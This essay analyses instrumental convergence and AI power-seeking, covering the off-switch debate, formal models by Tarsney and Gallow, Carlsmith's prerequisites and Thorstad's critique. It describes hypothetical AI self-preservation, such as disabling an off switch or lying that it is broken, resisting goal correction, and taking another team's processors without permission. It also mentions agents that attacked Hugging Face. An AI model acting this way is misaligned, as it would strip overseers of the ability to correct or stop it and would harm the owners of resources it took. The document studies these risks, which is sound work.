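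Before the two men got this far, Russell wrote that the behaviours he feared had nothing to do with emotions of survival or domination, so arguing about whether to build those emotions in was "completely missing the point." LeCun answered that it was "completely missing the point" to argue that such emotions inevitably lead to dangerous behaviour, which Russell had not argued. But LeCun immediately went on to ask why anyone would build a car without brakes, and that did address Russell's argument.

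### Are safeguards easy to add?

LeCun thought that adding simple terms to an AI's objective would prevent the behaviours that worried Russell, and that people could add more when something unforeseen went wrong. Pinker has made a similar argument since 2015, when he wrote that roboticists would need only the common sense that goes into designing food processors and table saws.

Some evidence supports their view. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time once it was told clearly that shutdown mattered more than the task, although this was an instruction to a trained model and not a term in an objective.

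The first difficulty in the coffee model is that the penalty can be too small. A penalty of 0.05 works when p is 0.01, but if the robot sees someone walking towards the switch and p rises to 0.1, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 and disabling it is worth 0.95, so the robot disables it. The penalty can also be too small when more cups are at stake. If the robot has 100 cups to deliver and would lose them all when switched off, then with a 1 percent chance of being switched off it loses one cup on average, which is twenty times the penalty.

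LeCun could fix this by making the penalty for touching the switch so large that it would outweigh any plausible chance of losing some coffee. But the penalty applies only to actions the designers thought of. The robot could still lock the kitchen door behind it, or tell the person that the switch is broken, without incurring the penalty.

This was Russell's main answer when Pinker raised the same objection in the Future of Life Institute debate. Pinker said that the frightening stories all involve a machine with a single goal, whereas engineers design even a car with brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell replied that many goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking would leave things out. An objective with a thousand terms might need another million that nobody had thought of. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things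 people value, he said, but a lot of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Under fairly general conditions, a system that optimises hard will give extreme values to whatever its objective omits, if doing so helps even slightly with what the objective includes.

Pinker also replies that a machine so literal-minded would not be intelligent. In his 2019 essay he says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence," and so is working out what a speaker meant. This fits badly with his argument that clever machines need not want to dominate us, which depends on intelligence and goals being separate. If they are separate, intelligence doesn't ensure that a machine will want what we meant. It could understand perfectly well that its owner would hate to find the door locked, and give this no weight.

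His argument is stronger when he says that engineers test things before relying on them. Russell agreed that they should, but doubted how thorough testing could be. Intel tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a fault that caused errors in some calculations. A test of a very capable machine would have to cover the machine together with the world it acts in.

LeCun argued that terms missing from an objective could be added later. He gave the example of Facebook, where he then worked, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own case, since a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. The example supports both arguments, because Facebook chose a bad objective but later changed it, and its software did nothing to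 prevent the change.

A more capable system might try to stop people from correcting its objective. Rewriting the coffee robot's objective so that it stops fetching coffee is much like switching it off, since there will be no coffee either way. The original objective therefore also has to protect people's ability to correct it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated much of the exchange, raised the related worry that as agents become more powerful, they get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives, the damage gets larger, and people have less time to react.

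Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not be, given the stakes. He also pointed out that even a good safeguard doesn't help if somebody careless or greedy leaves it out. LeCun had written that a person would have to be "rather incompetent" to build a powerful machine with no way to correct it. In 2026 LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right about the laboratories, they may leave out safeguards even if these are as easy to build as he says.

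### After the coffee arrives

LeCun's first reply to Russell was that the robot's instinct for self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This is correct in the model. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it loses nothing by being switched off, so any penalty above zero is enough to make it leave the switch alone. Gemini behaved this way when the shutdown request came after the maths problems.

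But an instrumental desire that lasts only the four minutes until the coffee arrives can have effects that last much longer. In Russell's version, the robot has already disabled the owner by the time the owner would like to turn it off. Disabling the off switch may be just as hard to undo.

The reply also works only for tasks that end. Olds's stock-market AI never reaches a point where it has made as much money as possible, and a robot that brings coffee every morning always has another morning ahead of it. LeCun would presumably answer that nobody should give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, as he wrote in his next point. That advice is sensible, but it makes this reply depend on the previous one. Even when a task has a clear end, the machine may be slightly unsure whether it has finished, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, and so have a small reason to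 stay on and check.

### Attacking people is usually a bad plan

Zador objected to a different part of Russell's story, the assumption that switching off the human is the robot's best solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he argued, attacking people is dangerous because they will retaliate. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. He thought the situations where killing all humans is the best plan were close to "a set of measure 0," a mathematical term for a set so small that a random pick has no chance of landing in it. He suggested that people think of killing first because humans so often resort to it.

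The coffee model can include this if we let r be the chance that people catch the robot tampering with the switch and stop it before it delivers the coffee. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − r − c, and the robot does it only when r + c is less than p. If r is 0.3 and p is 0.01, the robot leaves the switch alone even if its designers forgot to include a penalty (c = 0). Zador is therefore right that Russell's result depends on a world in which the button works and nobody retaliates. Russell said as much when he replied that he was describing the best policy in the problem as he had defined it.

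Real machines do face people who retaliate, which probably explains why a weak machine with a bad objective would do little harm. But r falls as the robot gets better at avoiding getting caught, and once it is below 0.01, the robot with no penalty disables the switch again. This safeguard is therefore least useful against highly capable machines, which are the ones people worry about most.

Zador's argument is also much stronger against killing than against quieter ways of gaining power. A robot runs hardly any risk by taking the back stairs to avoid the person with the switch, or by putting a forcefield around the switch, if it could. Russell pointed out that he was also trying to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off, so Zador had replaced one bad outcome with another, less violent one.

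LeCun added that machines have bodies that people can attack, just as a virus can kill someone far more intelligent than itself. He also proposed building a second machine whose only purpose is to neutralise the first. He said it would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones, but he gave no evidence for "always." Bengio, summarising the exchange, pointed out that the defending machine would be armed and that its designers could get its objective wrong too. LeCun later compared such machines to a police force with authority only over other AI systems. That limit is what the designers would intend, so the safety of the second machine, like that of the first, depends on their skill in setting its objective.

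Pinker similarly argues that a superintelligence without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat." This was easier to believe in 2019. People now give AI agents network access, passwords and company credit because the agents are of little use without them. OpenAI, for example, connected thousands of agents to computers without being tricked into it.

### How strong are instrumental goals?

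Only LeCun's last reply directly compares the two kinds of motive. He wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives." He argued that it would otherwise be hard to explain why orangutans and other non-social animals don't try to dominate.

This argument is partly right. The coffee robot values the coffee at 1 but will accept a penalty of at most 0.01 to keep itself running, so its reason to survive is a hundred times weaker than its reason to fetch coffee. An animal with a built-in fear of death would accept a far larger penalty. But the robot's reason is weak because the chance of being switched off, p, is low. If p were 0.9, the robot would accept a penalty of up to 0.9. And even a very weak reason is enough when nothing opposes it, as in Russell's original example.

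LeCun's orangutan example does little to support his argument. An animal that lives and feeds mostly alone would gain little from ordering others about, so it has hardly any instrumental reason to dominate them. To show that such reasons are weak, he would need an example of an animal that had a lot to gain from dominance, could work this out, and still didn't seek it.

Humans are a better test of how strong instrumental goals can be, and LeCun described them in the same thread. He wrote that laws work by creating instrumental subgoals. A person who would otherwise take a neighbour's bicycle leaves it alone to avoid punishment. He also said that the wish for social acceptance works this way, and that societies have relied on such methods for thousands of years. If instrumental goals can keep most people from stealing, they can also strongly affect what a machine does.

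LeCun would reply that this is why machines will be easier to control than people. A legislature can't change what a thief wants, so it relies on threats, while an engineer can write the prohibition into the machine's objective. In the coffee model, that means setting c above p, which works well only if the engineer also accounts for the kitchen door.

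## Which sense instrumental convergence requires

Stuart Russell could say exactly what the coffee robot would do because he made up everything about it, including its reward, its button and its perfect skill at finding the best policy. But instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents whose goals nobody knows in advance. It combines the usefulness claim, that power would help to achieve most goals, with the pursuit claim, that many capable agents will therefore pursue power. Neither claim requires the agent to feel a desire for power, and only the pursuit claim requires something inside the agent.

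### Having power and going after it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would help the agent achieve its ends. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his own ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take and he might well fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed, and what else the agent could do instead.

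Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Better technology would help her if she already had it, but stopping to develop it would delay the delivery.

Gallow points out that saying an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean either that power would be valuable to the AI if it had some, or that pursuing power would be rational for it. The first is easier to establish, but only the second lets us predict how the AI will behave. People often move straight from the phrase to the conclusion that the AI will probably try to gain power, which is another equivocation, though one that doesn't involve feelings.

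Some people reply that the attempt would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that Sia's downsides are small means assuming something about her desires, and by the orthogonality thesis we shouldn't guess those from her intelligence. He is right that intelligence doesn't determine how much she minds a delay. But it may well affect how long the delay is and how often she fails, and agents with very different goals care about both.

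The usefulness claim also has problems, starting with the meaning of "power". If power is the ability to pursue one's own ends without drawbacks, then more of it is useful by definition, and Gallow remarks that birthday candles without drawbacks are useful in the same sense. If power instead means having more options, more of it isn't always useful, because the options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them.

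It is also unclear what counts as helping a goal. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that both undermine the frightening conclusions people draw from the argument. Tarsney assumes in his framework that something helps an agent if it raises the agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

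### A random agent in a branching tree

Tarsney pictures an agent's situation as a tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. A plan for what to choose at each of the agent's forks, combined with the probabilities at the chance forks, gives each outcome a probability. Decision theorists call this set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries there.

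To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney generates them at random. A utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how much the agent values it, and he makes three assumptions about how likely the various functions are:

- Swapping numbers between outcomes doesn't make a function more or less likely.
- No function is out of the question from the start.
- The agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goal.

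The swapping rule resembles Turner and colleagues' count of rearrangements. But Tarsney doesn't need a Markov decision process or rewards that add up step by step. His random agent chooses whichever position has the higher expected utility, and picks at random if they tie.

Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more than less, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every way of generating goals that fits the three assumptions.

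### Four definitions of more power

Tarsney's simplest definition, inclusion, says that one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose an agent can have keys to rooms A and B, or keys to A, B and C, and it prefers one room to the other two. The third key helps only if the preferred room is C, which is true a third of the time. Otherwise the agent is indifferent between the two sets of keys and tosses a coin. It takes all three keys with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3), or 2/3, so power as inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

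Interiority is more demanding, because the better position has to extend the range of lotteries in every direction. Suppose that with four processors the forecasting agent can give any one of three outcomes an 80 percent chance, leaving 10 percent for each of the others. With forty processors, it can give any one of them a 90 percent chance, leaving 5 percent for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes does better with forty, so power as interiority is absolutely convergent.

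Real choices rarely fit either definition, since almost every action closes off something that another would have left open. So Tarsney tries a looser definition, permuted inclusion, which ignores which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. One position gives more power if its lotteries include all of the other's, and more, once we have relabelled the outcomes. Power in this sense is only weakly convergent, as one of his examples shows:

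| Position | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels A and B, the lottery for going up turns into the first lottery for going down. Going down counts as more powerful because it also offers a second lottery. But a random agent is equally likely to prefer A to B and go up, or to prefer B to A and go down. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it.

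Permuted interiority excludes such cases because it requires the better position, after the relabelling, to extend the range in every direction, as forty processors did. Tarsney proves that power in this sense is strictly convergent. It isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent may happen to want exactly what the less powerful position offers.

Gallow could say that these results are nearly true by definition. Tarsney grants that the proofs about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but he points out that the results affect how much risk an agent will accept. Suppose an agent values one of the three outcomes at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected value is 0.8 with four processors and 0.9 with forty, so it would accept up to a 1 in 9 chance of a worthless outcome to get the forty. An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 can expect 0.9 with four processors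 and 0.95 with forty, so it would accept at most a 1 in 19 chance. If the actual risk is 1 in 12, the first agent will go for the extra processors. The second won't, although they would help it too, which puts it in Gallow's position with the billion.

Tarsney thinks several of the usual examples of instrumental goals fit these definitions, with some idealisation. Free information never shrinks an agent's range of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority if they help with everything. Survival counts because a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing.

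Gallow disagrees about survival. He concludes that if Sia's desires are random, we shouldn't think she is more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival, though he does find a bias towards choices that leave her more choices later. The disagreement seems to depend partly on Tarsney's idealisation. Gallow allows Sia to have desires about her own existence, and if she wants only to be dead, she can't satisfy that desire by sitting still.

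### Where the ranking fails

All four of Tarsney's definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. He proves that, without further assumptions about how the agent gets its goals, no measure of power that ranks every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent veto any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. The other position lets it pick a favourite, which gets a probability of 1/2, while the other three get 1/6 each.

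An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It takes the veto, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while picking a favourite gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It picks a favourite, because that gives it a 1/2 chance of the outcome it likes, while the veto gives it a 1/3 chance. We can't say which position a random agent would choose until we know how common each type is.

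This limit matters less when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Absolute power is almost certainly out of reach in practice, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to expected utility. Most random agents would be tempted by it unless they had to give up a great deal to attempt it or were already doing very well. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up things they might like, such as a quiet private life. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about what an agent will do in such a world.

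### No feeling required

In Tarsney's framework, an agent's instrumental goals are its dispositions to choose between positions in the tree. An agent has power as an instrumental goal if it would choose the more powerful position over the less powerful one. This definition doesn't depend on how the choice feels, or even on whether the agent thinks about power.

The usefulness claim therefore requires only the option-keeping tendency, in Tarsney's more general version. It concerns how goals relate to situations, and it could be true of a world without agents. Its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone feels a desire for power or is observed to accumulate it. The bus driver's lottery win, for example, doesn't show that ten million pounds would help with most goals.

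Tarsney stipulates that his random agent always does what best serves its goals, so in his model the agent pursues whatever is worth pursuing. The agent's choice of power therefore doesn't prove the pursuit claim as well. Someone who wants to apply the result to a real system has to show that the system also does what best serves its goals.

Bostrom offers part of the connection when he says that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, and so to act in ways that achieve its goals. This is plausible, but an agent can recognise a reason without acting on it. Gallow, for example, presumably recognises that a billion would be useful but doesn't pursue it.

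*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of human extinction, predicts that a superintelligence will want the universe's resources for itself. It says this "desire" will appear in almost any intelligence that understands its environment and its own place there well enough. The page sensibly puts the word in quotation marks and adds that the machine needs no innate instinct to survive. It also assumes that the machine has some preferences that nothing could fully satisfy. But a machine could have such preferences and understand its environment perfectly, and still leave the resources alone because it objects to what it would have to do to get them.

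### What an agent needs in order to pursue power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to set out what else has to be true. He thinks people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and that he did so in earlier work. He considers what it would take for AI systems to "go rogue," meaning that they seek power in problematic ways nobody intended, and sorts the prerequisites into agency, motivation and incentives.

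To apply them to the forecasting agent, suppose the thirty-six extra processors belong to another team. The agent could get them by using that team's account without permission.

Four of the prerequisites concern agency:

- The agent can search for plans, compare them by some criteria and carry one out.
- Planning produces its behaviour in this case. If the number forty came from an engineer's setup file, the agent fails this condition, however well it can plan.
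- It sticks to the plan for long enough to finish it.
- Using the other team's account is among the plans that it considers.

To meet the motivation prerequisites, an agent must care at least a little about an outcome in the world, such as a finished forecast, and must care over a long enough time to get power and use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Hacking into a lot of extra computing power might help, but there may not be time.

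He spends longest on incentives, because he thinks people neglect them. The agent's motivations as a whole, not just some part of them, have to favour taking the processors over the best alternative. He compares the agent to an employee considering stealing $10 million from her company. She has to consider how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money if it means living under a false name, how much she objects to lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad it would be to get caught.

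In the simplest version we can put numbers on all this. Let S be the value to the agent of doing the job with its own four processors, V the value of having the other team's as well, i how much it objects to taking them, F the value of getting caught, and q its chance of success. It takes them only if

q × (V − i) + (1 − q) × F > S.

Suppose that S is 0.90, V is 0.98 and F is 0.50. An agent with no objection to taking the processors (i = 0) will take them if its chance of success is above about 83 percent. If it objects a little (i = 0.05), it needs a chance above about 94 percent. If i is 0.08 or more, it will leave the processors alone even if success is certain. Agents for which the processors are equally useful, with a gain of 0.08, can therefore behave in opposite ways because their objections differ slightly. If the company improved the ordinary option with better software, raising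 S to 0.97, even an agent with no objection would need a chance of about 98 percent.

Carlsmith expects that AI agents will meet the agency and motivation prerequisites by default, or come close, because companies want systems that can run a week-long project or help a business grow over several years. He finds it much less clear that incentives will favour going rogue. He says the classic arguments are mostly about an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and if it objects to one route it can probably find another. Using a different method, Tarsney similarly found that instrumental convergence is most predictive when near-absolute power is within reach.

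Carlsmith uses "motivations" to mean the criteria an agent uses to choose between plans, and his list of prerequisites doesn't include feelings. An agent that meets all the prerequisites has an instrumental desire for power, which the pursuit claim requires. The option-keeping tendency isn't enough, because it can hold for an agent that chooses by tossing a coin. The claim isn't about observed accumulation of power either, because an agent can gain power without pursuing it, or pursue it and fail.

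### Four agents

**An agent that only imitates.** Suppose the forecasting agent reserves forty processors because it is imitating an over-cautious engineer, and would have reserved forty even on a system that could use only four. The usefulness of the processors doesn't explain what it did, so this case isn't an example of the pursuit claim. But usefulness can explain what a better imitator does. A program that imitated a chess champion well enough to win new games would have to work out which moves win. In the same way, a model that convincingly plays an ambitious machine in situations no story covers has to find plans that would work there. While it stays in character, it can meet the agency prerequisites, and if it breaks into someone's account, it harms the owner even though it is playing a role.

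**An agent that only follows rules** fails Carlsmith's motivation prerequisites because it doesn't care about outcomes. A rule such as "reserve forty for every job" may lead it to gain control, as the bakery chain's rule did, and a rule against touching other teams' accounts may stop it. In both cases, the usefulness claim doesn't help predict its behaviour.

An agent that plans but also has rules is different, since its rules count as objections and a large enough i will outweigh the benefit. Tarsney concedes that power can't be absolutely convergent for agents with this kind of aversion, because the aversion might be arbitrarily strong. But he thinks such agents might still choose power more often than not, because if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it. That argument is much weaker for an agent whose developers have trained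 it to dislike power-seeking and tested whether the training worked.

An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes has no reason to start a campaign that produces results next year. But it does have a reason to take anything it can get and use within ten minutes, such as processors on a cloud account, which take seconds to reserve. The pursuit claim can therefore hold for small amounts of power but fail for large ones. A faster agent can get and use more in ten minutes, so the short horizon is less reassuring for a fast agent than for a slow one.

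An agent that plans but feels nothing compares plans, sees that the extra processors would raise its chance of success, expects to get away with taking them, has no objection, and takes them. It meets all of Carlsmith's prerequisites, so the pursuit claim applies to it in full. An otherwise identical agent with feelings would do the same unless its feelings changed one of the numbers. Enjoyment of control would raise V, while guilt would raise i. Feelings can therefore affect what an agent does by changing how it values its options, but an agent without feelings could have the same values.

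### Does a rational agent keep its goals?

All this assumes that the agent still has its goal when the power becomes useful. Tarsney explicitly assumes that his agents are certain their utilities won't change. Bostrom defends the assumption by arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to stop anyone, including itself, from altering them. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

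Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't supply Bostrom's reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) describes instrumental rationality as taking necessary and effective means to our ends. Someone who has decided to give up smoking but keeps buying cigarettes is being irrational. But if she drops the decision and then buys a packet, she no longer has an end that the cigarettes would frustrate. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that, likewise, any agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

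The strongest objection came up in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing at anything she wants. The critic replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

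Southan answered other critics by saying that Marian's kind of failure doesn't count, because by the time it happens the goal is no longer hers. The two sides are scoring the future differently. If Marian scores both days by the goal she has now, leaving the button alone is bad because the wall won't be blue. If she scores each day by the goal she has on that day, she loses nothing by leaving it alone. Another commenter pointed out that an agent trying to maximise the second kind of score would want to give itself very easy goals straight away. Southan said he wasn't assuming that. He claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't leave the agent with a goal it is failing to achieve, and he doesn't predict that AIs will abandon theirs.

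The critics seem right about the agents that Bostrom and Tarsney have in mind. An agent that ranks final outcomes by its present goal will rank a blue wall above a bare one, whatever it will want tomorrow, and so will press the button. But Southan, Ward and Semler are right that not every goal has to work like this, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't guarantee that an AI's goals will. Southan accepted that it is plausible that AIs will have self-preserving preferences, perhaps because people's preferences are like that. But he replied that this is an additional assumption about AIs, and that instrumental convergence was supposed to hold for minds utterly unlike ours.

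The objection leaves much of the case for power intact. If the forecasting agent reserves processors on Tuesday and uses them on Tuesday, it has the same goal throughout. Failing to reserve them could then be an ordinary failure to take the means to its end. The objection matters more for power that takes years to gain, because an agent halfway through such a project could drop both the project and the goal it served without being irrational in their sense.

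The same reasoning seems to apply to survival, which Tarsney treats as a form of power. If someone switches off the coffee robot on its way to the kitchen, the coffee never arrives, but by then the robot no longer has the goal of fetching it. If failing at a goal doesn't count against an agent that has lost the goal, then a robot that lets itself be switched off makes no mistake either. But the robot still wanted the coffee when it let the person reach the switch, and anyone who finds the conclusion hard to accept for that reason has a reason to side with Marian's critic.

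## From keeping options open to ruling over people

People who warn about AI can equivocate on "power" just as easily as people who think the warnings are silly. They might argue like this:

1. An agent with more power is better able to achieve most goals.
2. So a capable agent will probably seek power.
3. An agent that seeks power tries to control people.
4. So a capable agent will probably try to control people.

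In the first two steps, "power" means the ability to achieve goals, which is roughly what the theorems measure. In the last two, it means command over others. The forecasting agent is better able to achieve goals with forty processors than with four. But if the other thirty-six were idle, the agent has taken nothing from anyone and has not gained command over others.

### Power to and power over

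Political philosophers call these "power to", the ability to do something or bring it about, and "power over", the ability to make other people do what one wants or to decide what happens to them. A sailor alone in the Atlantic with a sound boat and a year's food has plenty of power to act, but no power over anyone. A prison guard has power over three hundred men, though he may have little power to choose his own days off.

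Social Theory Applied's *social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes the social psychologist Sik Hung Ng, who found the same division between schools of theory. Theorists who think society rests on consensus emphasise "power to" and how it binds people together, while those who think it rests on conflict emphasise "power over" and coercion.

Philosophers also disagree about how "power to" and "power over" are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat "power over" as a kind of "power to", the ability to impose one's will on others. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think that "power" has two different meanings and that looking for a single account of both is a mistake.

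The four-step argument fails on either view. If Pitkin is right, it is an ordinary equivocation, like the one about death and happiness. If Allen is right, controlling people is one ability among many, and an agent can gain others without that one, just as a shopper can buy more fruit without buying more pears.

The argument needs the further premise that controlling people is a good way for the agent to get what it wants. This is sometimes true. For example, the public health official could do more about yellow fever once the port inspectors answered to her. But how often it is true depends on the agent's goals and its other options.

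### A theorem and a conjecture

Turner and colleagues use "power" in both senses in their 2021 paper. In the introduction, they write that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans. They mention an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine trying to prove a famous mathematical conjecture turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computing equipment. But they prove results only about "power to" and about when keeping options open is optimal for most rearrangements of a reward function.

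In their closing discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment."

Unlike the theorem, the conjecture involves resources and harm to other people. An agent can keep its options open without owning anything, as it does when it takes the right-hand door in the corridor. The theorem also doesn't cover other people's power, because its model contains only one agent that makes choices, and anyone else is part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. Proving the conjecture would require calculating how well those other people could pursue their own goals and showing that they do worse as the agent gains POWER.

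Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. They also cite research on games between a person and a machine, in which machines that tried to minimise the person's influence over what happened next became adversaries, while those that tried to maximise it became helpful.

So the paper itself doesn't equivocate. Somebody who cites the theorem as proof that AI will take resources from people does.

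### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Thorstad (2026) examines this gap in more detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He starts from Carlsmith's argument about what will happen by 2070. According to Carlsmith, building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents, which pursue what people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. The problem will grow until humanity has no power left, which will be an existential catastrophe.

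Carlsmith says "power over humans", so he isn't relying on the ambiguity. But he and others support the argument with the instrumental convergence thesis, which Thorstad thinks is too weak for that. Like Gallow, Thorstad separates the usefulness claim from the pursuit claim. He adds that even if many agents will pursue power, they may not pursue very much of it. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the disempowerment claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control.

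Thorstad uses his own attitude to money as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

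The formula in the last section used a single number, i, for how much an agent objects to taking what it wants. Thorstad's example suggests that i increases with the severity of what the agent has to do to other people. An agent's objection to borrowing a colleague's processors might be too weak to stop it, while its objection to disempowering everyone is more than strong enough.

Thorstad has ordinary human scruples, which limits what the example can show about AI. People who fear AI do so because it may lack those scruples.

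### What if the agent has no such scruples?

Thorstad considers an argument that starts from this worry. According to the argument, people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, which will probably pursue power until they disempower humanity. He replies that the term "misaligned" is too broad, because it would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which nobody would need to fear.

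The argument works only if agents have a much worse fault. It could be what Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, where they care far too little about people losing control. Or it could be what he calls rapid swamping, where they care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

He accepts that machines can learn the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such examples often involve very simple systems and show far less misalignment than the argument requires.

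To support this, he tried one of Stuart Russell's stories on the language model GPT-4o. In the story, people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. GPT-4o replied that it wouldn't do this and gave sensible moral reasons.

The reply is good evidence that GPT-4o could tell what was wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with a task to finish and a network to do it on. Thorstad's paper dates from June 2026. In July, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised a limit without respecting it, and a chat with a model can't rule that out. (Breaking into a company is a long way from disempowering humanity, though, so the attack does little for the disempowerment claim.)

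### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad then turns to Turner and colleagues' theorem and makes three objections to using it as support for the disempowerment claim.

Thorstad calls one of them premise shifting. Suppose a machine has already begun to take over, and someone says that people can just switch it off. The theorem gives a reason to expect the machine to resist. But people wanted to know why it would begin to take over, and he thinks the theorem doesn't help much to explain that.

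A defender could say that seeking POWER is itself dangerous, but Thorstad replies that more POWER only makes an agent better able to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. A defender could also say that keeping options open requires as many resources as possible, but this restates the conjecture. Even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

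This seems to be Thorstad's strongest objection, and Turner and colleagues largely concede it. But Thorstad may go slightly too far in treating resistance to shutdown as a problem only when an agent pursues something terrible. The theorem also covers agents with harmless goals, and a whale-saving machine that nobody can switch off has already taken some control away from its owners.

He calls another objection "threat durability." A threat matters less if engineers can easily remove it, and he suggests removing this one by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

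Suppose an agent can settle in either of two rooms or switch off. If each of these three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is best for two-thirds of goals. Now replace "off" with a Dreamland of ten states. The agent can stay in any of these states, so ten of the twelve final states are in Dreamland, and going there is best for five-sixths of goals.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers could deal with the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value all ten states about equally. He has some sympathy with this answer. But if ten nearly identical states deserve no more weight than one, counting states was never a good way to predict whether an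 agent would avoid shutdown. The robot that could power down in any of three positions raised the same difficulty.

A defender does have an answer to this. Agents that people build to do useful work will mostly care about things outside themselves, such as forecasts or whales. Those goals distinguish between many states of the outside world and hardly at all between one imaginary sheep and the next. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents value, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to do without one. (Going to Dreamland would also be a poor substitute for an off switch in practice. By the same count, most agents would leave for it on their first morning at work.)

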